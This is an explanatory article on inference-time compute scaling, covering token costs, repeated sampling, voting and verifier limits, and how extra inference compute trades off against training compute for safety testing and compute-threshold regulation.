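# Inference-time compute scaling and its safety implications

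## What does it mean to spend more compute at inference?

A large language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens (pieces of text, most of them a short word or part of one), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model runs a new calculation for each request, which is called inference. The developer pays for training compute once, but someone pays for inference compute (called "test-time compute" in many papers) every time the model is used. The amount is partly a choice, because the same model can write fifty tokens on a problem or five million.

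Until 2024 developers made models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more text. They now also rely on inference compute, because a model with the same parameters solves more problems when it writes a longer solution, makes many attempts or runs as several copies at once. This makes safety testing and regulation harder because a model's capabilities depend more on how much inference compute it uses. Tests on a small inference budget may not show what the model can do with a larger one, and rules based on training compute don't account for the compute users add later.

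### What a token costs

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. To produce one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule of thumb to the early work on scaling laws. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so for these models N counts only the active parameters. Training needs about three times as much compute per token, according to *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025), because the calculation also has to run backwards to work out how each parameter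 should change.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 3 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP to train. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴, or 2 × 10¹⁵, FLOP, which is one three-billionth of the training compute. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a specifications page for one of the company's 2026 models, lists a price of $25 per million output tokens. At that rate, the answer costs 25 cents, 64 such answers cost $16 and a thousand cost $250. Customers who can wait for batch processing pay half.

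The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it: 4 × layers × attention width × L, where L is the number of tokens in the text so far. If the invented model has 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, the new term adds only about 7% to the compute for a 10,000-token answer, but it exceeds the 2N term once L passes roughly 76,000. One text of 640,000 tokens would need nearly five times the compute of 64 separate texts of 10,000 tokens, even though the total number of tokens is the same.

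### The methods, on one task

Suppose an online store charges the wrong sales tax on some orders, and a programmer asks a model to find and fix the bug.

Serial scaling uses more inference compute on one longer attempt, with later steps building on earlier ones. Its simplest form is a longer chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before answering or acting. The model follows one order through the code, suspects a rounding error, works an example by hand, finds that the rounding is fine and turns to the table of tax rates. A developer can train a model to reason for longer or force it to. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called s1, which cuts the reasoning off at a set length or extends it by inserting the word "Wait". Longer reasoning helps when the model can catch its own mistakes. When it can't, an early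 error affects every later step, and the survey cites work in which accuracy rises with length and then falls.

A model that only reasons about the shop's code has to guess at facts it could look up with tools. Those tools come from a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model, which also gives it memory and a division of labour. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness and describe a loop in which it builds the prompt, calls tools, tracks the state of the work and repeats, without a human. A model in such a loop is an agent. The agent opens files, runs the shop's tests, edits a line and runs the tests again, perhaps for hours.

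The record of all this eventually outgrows the context window, the most text the model can read at once (a million tokens for the current Claude models). Before that happens, the scaffold can have the model write a summary and continue from it. A long agent run is still serial scaling, and it needs informative feedback from the tools and summaries that keep what the agent will need later. For example, if the summary omits that the rate table was fine, the agent may check it again.

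Rereading context also costs money. If an agent makes 200 calls, each with 100,000 tokens of context and 2,000 tokens of new text, the new text costs $10 at Claude Opus 5 prices. Rereading the context costs another $10 if it is in the provider's cache, at 50 cents per million tokens, or $100 at the full input price.

Parallel scaling uses the compute to run several attempts or instances (running copies of a model) side by side. The programmer could send the same request 64 times. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts will differ, and something then has to choose among them. Majority voting picks the most common answer. This works well for problems with a short answer but poorly for code, since two good repairs rarely match character for character. Voting could still be used across the 64 attempts to choose which function contains the fault.

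Voting also needs the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. The attempts are generated separately, but they are not statistically independent, because copies of one model share its parameters and can share a misreading. When they do, more votes only make the error look more certain. The gain also varies a lot from test to test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a vote among 64 attempts raised the o1 model's score from 74% to 83% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

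With a good verifier, a model can succeed even if few of its attempts are correct. A verifier is whatever decides which attempt is correct, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a learned scorer or a person. If the shop has a list of past orders with the correct tax, one working repair among 64 is enough. The relevant measure is then coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. OpenAI tested this on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using a model it had trained further for programming. Contest rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 points on average, while selecting them with public tests, tests the model wrote itself and a learned scorer raised the score to 213. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal line. It did so without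 selecting among its programs, since the contest's own grader in effect served as the verifier.

Best-of-N means drawing N outputs and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. It works where no conclusive test exists, but it is only as good as the scorer. On the AIME, using a learned scorer to pick from 1,000 o1 answers solved 13.9 of 15 problems (93%), compared with 12.5 for the vote among 64. The gain of about one and a half problems took some sixteen times as many samples. A larger N is not always safer, because it also makes the outputs more likely to include a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. Given enough candidates, a scorer that favors tidy code will select a tidy repair that still charges the wrong tax.

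Tree search keeps unfinished attempts and evaluates them along the way. The model might open three lines of inquiry (rounding, the rate table, the lookup of the customer's address), take each a step further, drop the least promising and split the best one again. The branches run in parallel, with serial steps along each. Tree search needs an evaluator that can grade unfinished work, which is harder than grading a finished repair. Niu and colleagues identify the characteristic failure as a noisy evaluator pruning the branch that would have succeeded.

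Several agents can also divide the work. One reproduces the fault, another reads the tax code, a third goes through recent changes, and a lead agent combines the findings. Most of this runs in parallel, though some agents have to wait for others. The agents do different jobs and read each other's messages, so they are even less independent than repeated samples. Dividing the work helps if the task splits into separate parts and coordinating the agents takes less effort than the division saves. It probably wouldn't help with a fault confined to one line of one file.

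The best method depends partly on the problem's difficulty. The survey reports that when Snell and colleagues compared methods at fixed inference budgets, easier problems tended to gain from step-by-step revision, while harder problems still within the model's ability tended to gain from broader search.

### From voting to budgets of millions of tokens

Most of these ideas are older than the products that made them famous. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to rank many solutions to school mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting (under the name "self-consistency") followed in 2022, as did DeepMind's AlphaCode, which generated large numbers of programs and filtered them by their behaviour. Tree of Thoughts, a form of tree search, came in 2023. Researchers mostly added these methods to models that had not been trained to make good use of the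 extra tokens.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result, to make the model's long chains of thought productive. The announcement included a chart of o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME plotted against test-time compute, and the dots climb in roughly a straight line. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, the next 15 require another tenfold increase.

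Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that OpenAI put no numbers on that axis and that plain repeated sampling produces similar lines through the middle of the range. The chart therefore shows that more compute helped o1, but not by how much o1 beat repeated sampling. Such a line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The extra compute also took time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 tasks that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the long reasoning, finished in 30 minutes.

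By January 2025 o1's successor, o3, cost about $3,000 per puzzle at its highest setting. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from that month, argued that at such prices thieves would find a smaller model easier to steal but hard to run, and developers could not cheaply deploy huge numbers of copies on the day training ended. In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next one. A developer can spend heavily on inference, keep the successful solutions and train a successor to reach them directly, so that it pays for the extra inference once instead of at every use. The premise that inference is expensive is also fragile because the post itself estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year.

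In 2026 customers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from low to max and recommends the second highest for agent and coding runs of over 30 minutes "with token budgets in the millions". The effort level is a signal to the model rather than a strict token budget, meaning a maximum number of tokens per attempt. A separate setting caps the output of each response. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes a similar range for GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default. On 16 October 2026 OpenAI also began to let eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers send one request to several agents working in parallel, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026).

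The effect of a higher effort setting depends on the model. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave 11 models the same 20 programming tickets, once at default effort and once at the highest available. GPT-6 Astra improved from 35% to 53%, Claude Fable 5.1 stayed at 32%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 28% to 23%. Running all the models cost about $4,100 at maximum effort, compared with $2,250 at the defaults, and runs took about twice as long. With only 20 tickets, the smaller changes may be noise, though Astra's gain is harder to dismiss.

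### Equal capability, equal compute, equal cost

People can mean three different things when they claim that a weaker model (one that succeeds less often at the same token budget) can match a stronger one if it gets more inference compute.

An equal-capability comparison fixes a result, such as repairing 60% of a set of software faults, and measures what each system spends to reach it. These comparisons go out of date quickly because a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* lists reasons for this, including small models that learn from the reasoning of large ones, more concise reasoning and better hardware. Two systems with equal scores on one test may still differ on other tasks and in behaviour.

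An equal-compute comparison gives both systems the same number of FLOP. Prucs and colleagues make this possible for 19 open models by plotting accuracy against the FLOP each model used per question. In published results, the systems' compute ranges often don't overlap. On ARC Prize's puzzles, o3 scored far higher than o1, but according to the essay for Forethought, even o3's low setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than a thousand times as much. So nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap came from the better model rather than the extra compute.

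An equal-cost comparison gives both systems the same amount of money, which can buy different numbers of FLOPs because the price of a FLOP varies. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains that when a model writes text, the bottleneck is usually how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. A provider that serves many requests together spreads each reading over all of them, which lowers the price per FLOP. The price also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model is less efficient to serve than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters.

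Comparing two models at equal cost can give them different token budgets than comparing them at equal compute. Anthropic's price table lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so at equal cost Sonnet gets four times as many tokens as Fable. If Fable had eight times as many active parameters as Sonnet, Sonnet would get about eight times as many tokens at equal compute, or about twice its equal-cost budget. The table gives no parameter counts, so an outsider can check the equal-cost comparison but not the equal-compute one.

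*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* defines the cost per correct answer as the price per token times the number of tokens, divided by accuracy. A 25-cent answer that is right half the time costs 50 cents per correct answer. The formula leaves out waiting time and the cost of checking which answers are right. If checking takes an hour of a programmer's time, the price of the tokens is small by comparison. Waiting time depends on how the compute is spent. With enough chips, 64 parallel attempts finish about as soon as one, whereas a chain of thought 64 times as long takes at least 64 times as long to write.

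## How much do repeated attempts add, and what limits the gain?

Each further attempt at the sales-tax bug raises the chance that at least one repair is correct. But the programmer still has to pick out a correct repair, and on many tasks the chance of doing so stops rising after a few dozen attempts.

### Coverage for independent attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

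1 − (1 − p)^k

and coverage is the average of this quantity over all the tasks.

If the probability p of solving a task in one attempt is 0.02 on every task, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) is about 87%. If p is instead 0.04 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average success rate is still 2%, but coverage after 100 attempts is half of 1 − 0.96^100, or about 49%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. A tester who runs each task once would expect the same score in both cases.

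Real benchmarks usually contain tasks of varying difficulty. The bottom row of this table shows an invented benchmark with four equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.04 on half, 0 on half | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
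| Four groups, 0.1 down to 0.0001 | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

The chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average success rate in the bottom row still rises slowly, because each tenfold increase in attempts brings the success rate on one group of tasks close to 100% but only begins to raise it on the next group.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates give a figure of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

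### Large Language Monkeys and its scaling law

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They also made up to 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public code repositories. For these they used another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, in a scaffold that let it browse and edit the code.

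DeepSeek's coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%, but this comparison doesn't hold compute equal. When the models used the same scaffold, five DeepSeek attempts per bug covered 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weaker model therefore solved more bugs for less money, provided that there was a way to identify which of its five repairs worked.

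Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fits coverage well:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Both constants are negative when coverage rises with k. At one attempt, the logarithm of coverage equals a. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench figures alone gives a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. That curve would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts and 80% at 25,000, so each further gain of 10 to 14 points requires ten times as many attempts in total.

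That extrapolation is only an illustration. The researchers describe their fits as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly deviated from the curve on formal proofs. The curve also assumes that enough attempts will solve every task, but Pythia, an older family of open models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later explained the slow curve. It confirmed that success on each problem follows the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it depends on how many of them have success rates close to zero. Specifically, −ln c falls as k^(−β) if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(β−1) near zero, and under mild conditions only if it does. A smaller β means more problems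 with tiny chances of success and a slower gain. Without this tail of very hard problems, coverage rises faster than any power law. On synthetic data, forecasting the exponent by first estimating the distribution of success rates gave equally good estimates with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

### Retries with current agents

The models in those experiments are old, but uneven difficulty still limits what retries add. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026), eleven agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which required finding and repairing security flaws in real software without a description of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64.2% of attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, four attempts would have solved 98% of them, but they solved 72.8%. Astra passed 138 tasks all four times and failed 68 all four times, so retries made a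 difference on only 44.

An agent with consistent results gains less from retries than an erratic one with the same average score. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and rose from 67.1% to 79.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks and rose from a single-attempt score of 57.6% to 73.6%, slightly above Astra with the same number of attempts. Its attempts cost $0.04 each on average, compared with $3.87 for Astra.

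Four failed attempts don't show that a task is out of reach, because a model with a 5% chance of solving it on each attempt would still fail all four 81% of the time. The benchmark also counts an attempt as a failure when a safety filter blocks the request, so Astra may have failed some of the tasks it never solved because of blocked requests rather than a lack of skill.

In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software tasks, Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt brought the total to 17, and a third to 18. The third attempt added less than the second, as expected, but the sample is small.

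Developers who tune a scaffold for its average score may also get less coverage than they could have. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared candidate scaffolds on 300 tasks from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with 128 attempts per task. The scaffold with the highest single-attempt accuracy did not have the highest coverage. A scaffold can raise its average by solving the same tasks more often, which is of little use if a verifier needs only one success per task.

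### Why voting stops improving

Coverage is the success rate a user would get with a perfect verifier. Without one, the success rate can be much lower. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per MATH problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting answers by majority voting, a learned scorer and a mixture of both, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

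Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain the stall with what they call the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value, of a distribution. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over many other answers. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the correct answer. But as the number of votes grows, the correct answer's share approaches 30% and the leading wrong answer's approaches 40%, so the wrong answer wins almost every time. On this question, a large vote is therefore less accurate than a single attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

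If 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, a large vote almost always returns the correct answer. Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and additional attempts can't raise that share.

Bay and Yearick tested repeated attempts on 500 competition problems, sampling 256 answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts, after which it stayed nearly flat, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, climbed to 88%. So for 43% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that voting did not select. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong, but its wrong answers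 were too scattered for any one of them to outnumber the correct answer.

The gap also appears outside mathematics. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to point to a particular button or icon in a screenshot. Choosing perfectly among eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. Choosing the most central of the eight points added almost nothing, because often only one or two were correct.

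### What correlation does and doesn't limit

The same paper by Bay and Yearick derives a correlation ceiling, which is easy to misapply. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. For the purpose of measuring average accuracy, n attempts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth fewer than ten, because each new attempt mostly repeats what the earlier ones already revealed. In the logs from *Large Language Monkeys*, ρ lay between about 0.4 and 0.6. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore reveal about as much about a model's benchmark score as two independent observations would. An evaluator who wants a precise score should add problems, not attempts.

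This ceiling doesn't cap retries on a single problem. Nearly all the correlation came from differences in difficulty, since two attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the small model on the same problems and found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007. Once the task is fixed, separate attempts by one model therefore behave almost like independent draws. They share a success rate and tend toward the same mistakes, so a vote can settle on a wrong answer, but a verifier can still find a rare success. This result comes from one small model with fixed settings and attempts that ran separately, and it doesn't carry over to agents that read each other's messages.

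Even so, when tasks vary in difficulty, retries raise coverage across a benchmark by less than the average success rate suggests. In the example with p = 0.04 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, ρ is only about 0.02, yet coverage after 100 attempts is 49%, compared with 87% if every task had p = 0.02.

A second model adds coverage if it is better at the tasks that the current one still fails, which is less common than one might expect from the number of available models. Iyengar reports a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across problems. The best agents in *CWE-bench* look more complementary: Claude Opus 5.5 alone covered 198 of the 250 tasks, while Opus, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together covered 226. But the three together had twelve attempts to Opus's four, and cost about four and a half times as much. The comparison doesn't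 show how many tasks Opus would have covered with twelve attempts.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can rescue a correct answer that voting would lose, but most verifiers also let some wrong answers through. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after N attempts is

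(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in the second pair of brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as N grows, leaving a/s, which is the verifier's precision, or the share of accepted answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for a system that keeps sampling until its verifier accepts an answer.

Suppose p is again 0.02 and the verifier accepts every correct answer but only 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces about 200 correct answers and 9,800 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts 98, so precision is 67%. With 100 attempts, the system succeeds 64% of the time, although coverage is 87%, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above 67%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would do better than this system even without a verifier. If p were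 0.2, the limit with the same verifier would be 96%.

This is the core argument of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws". The study used two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. The basic tests served as the verifier, and the thorough tests showed whether an accepted program was correct. In one exercise, which asked for only the positive numbers in a list, an accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers. The basic tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

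Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could never match it by retrying against the same tests, however much compute they used. Most of the effect came from exercises with particularly poor tests, which suggests that better tests could raise the limit on accuracy considerably. The experiments cover short coding exercises with human-written tests, so the exact limits may not apply to longer agent tasks, but the accuracy of accepted answers still limits the gain from retrying.

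Iyengar finds that, on three sets of programming problems, the verifier accepts a larger share of the wrong answers from more capable models. More of a stronger model's accepted answers are still correct because it makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes it does make are harder to catch.

More attempts can also make the overall result worse if wrong answers do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if compute were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Programs for easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The decline was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much gentler for the Code Llama models, and the researchers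 found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts regraded solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, the experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be false positives, compared with 49% on problems where it took five to eight attempts. Many of the false positives were lucky guesses that reached the correct final answer through broken reasoning. When two language models regraded the same kind of solutions, the false-positive rates were much lower, at most 24% on the hardest group.

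Brown and colleagues had found fewer lucky guesses. They read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged more than 90% of them sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. The two studies used different models and problems, so the rate of lucky guesses probably has to be measured separately for each use.

Asking several models to judge an answer helps less than it might seem to, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite an experiment in which the errors of nine judge models correlated at about 0.39, so their nine votes were worth roughly two independent ones. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote lowers precision whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the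 acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

### Tasks with and without an automatic check

A proof checker is the most favourable case for repeated attempts. It accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero and coverage becomes actual success. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, more attempts can usually make up for it. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

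Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same repair. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite was also graded with the same tests that would be used to pick out a successful repair, so a faulty repair that passed them would count as a success. Stroebl and colleagues could detect such errors only because they had a second, stricter set of tests.

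In computer security, an agent can check its work more easily when attacking than when defending. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that running an exploit shows whether it works, while a repair may block one attack but leave its variants open, or simply disable the feature. Their benchmark has tests designed to catch both problems. A company that repairs its own server usually lacks such tests, so it can't count on the 79% that Opus reached with four attempts. It may get something closer to the 67% that Opus reached with one.

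There is no test to run on a research plan or a legal memo, so a person, a learned scorer or another model has to choose among the attempts. A learned scorer limits the gain from best-of-N. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores.

The number of attempts worth making therefore has to be worked out case by case. Iyengar's planning method uses a small pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, in which the correct answers have already been marked, by a person if no automatic check exists. On new tasks, the method's choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

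## Can a weaker model with more inference compute match a stronger one?

A weaker model can often match a stronger model's score with more inference compute, provided that the gap is modest and the weaker model already solves some of the tasks. Published estimates differ on how much extra inference compute makes up for a given reduction in training compute, partly because some researchers count tokens, others FLOP and others dollars.

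### Curves of equal capability

We can plot AI systems on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. A curve through all the systems that score 70% on some test connects systems of equal capability. Moving left along it means training a model with less compute and running it for longer to get the same score. If each tenfold cut in training compute always required the same proportional increase in inference compute, the curve would be a straight diagonal line, and a tiny model could match any larger one by writing enough tokens.

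Measured curves look more like the letter L. A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, helps explain why:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts per task. The other letters are constants fitted to data, and the error falls as coverage rises. More attempts shrink only the last term. If the other terms already add up to more error than the target score allows, no number of attempts will help, so the curve becomes vertical. More training shrinks only the two middle terms, and the model still needs enough attempts to bring the last one down, so the curve flattens out at the bottom. Between these two extremes, more inference compute can make up for less training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts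 the length of this range at "often a few orders of magnitude".

### The first estimates

Later work usually starts from a rule of thumb given by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They studied several techniques, including repeated sampling, tree search in the board game Hex, and training small models on extra data, and estimated how much training compute a developer could save without losing performance.

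| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 2–3 OOM | about 2 OOM |
| Tasks with cheap checks and cheap parallel attempts | 5–6 OOM | 3–4 OOM |

An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states the comparison in the first row in reverse, saying that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training.

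The bottom row is the least certain because it relies on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, and on a fitted curve that Villalobos and Atkinson extended over twice the range of the data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, the tradeoff reached its limit at about 1.45 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training. On math problems, extra attempts stopped helping even with a perfect verifier. The estimates predate models trained to reason at length and exclude tasks that need specific facts or narrow skills such as rhyming.

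Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a PaLM 2 model from Google with one about 14 times its size on competition mathematics, keeping total compute equal, including training. The large model answered each question once, while the small one used the compute saved by its smaller size to revise its answers or run a search guided by a learned scorer.

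If the large model has M times as many parameters and both models train on the same text, the small one can write

M + 3 × (D_train / D_use) × (M − 1)

times as many tokens for the same total compute. D_train is the number of training tokens, and D_use is the number of tokens the large model writes while in service. With M = 14, the small model gets about 260 times as many tokens if D_use is 0.16 times D_train, but only 16 times as many if D_use is 22 times D_train. A model in heavy use leaves less compute per question, because the saving in training has to cover more questions.

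The small model generally won on easy questions and under light use. The large one was usually better on hard questions or under heavy use, and on the hardest questions extra inference helped the small model very little. The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues had trained it specially to revise, and they did not count the compute for the 2,048 samples used to estimate each question's difficulty. They also gave the large model no extra inference, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with the same methods.

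### The 2026 analysis from MIRI's fellowship

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has proposed an international agreement that would cap training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written for a MIRI fellowship, examines whether extra inference compute could make up for such a cap.

The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and most of the training-compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis covered GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a broad expert-level test called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each band. A second version also grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an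 order of magnitude wide.

In each half-year of model releases, average scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher at the same number of tokens and generally reached their best score at a larger token budget than older models. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget.

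These curves don't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget, because each band contains different models. A model that writes a lot may be inefficient, and its low score would then look like a plateau. Even a real plateau for one model can come from a limit on turns or time, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, so it mostly concerns serial scaling.

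Its main finding is that a model trained with one order of magnitude (OOM) less compute needs about 1.4 OOM more inference compute to match the original's performance. The figure comes from a 70% score on GPQA Diamond, which the more heavily trained models reached with 111,300 tokens for the whole test and models with a tenth of the training compute reached with 1.6 million. But those token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. A gap of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens.

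Both numbers fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 OOM, so the error doesn't overturn the conclusion. The data couldn't support a precise estimate anyway, because the bands are half an OOM wide, and two models from bands whose centres are 1 OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. The models also differ in age, and newer ones perform better with the same training compute.

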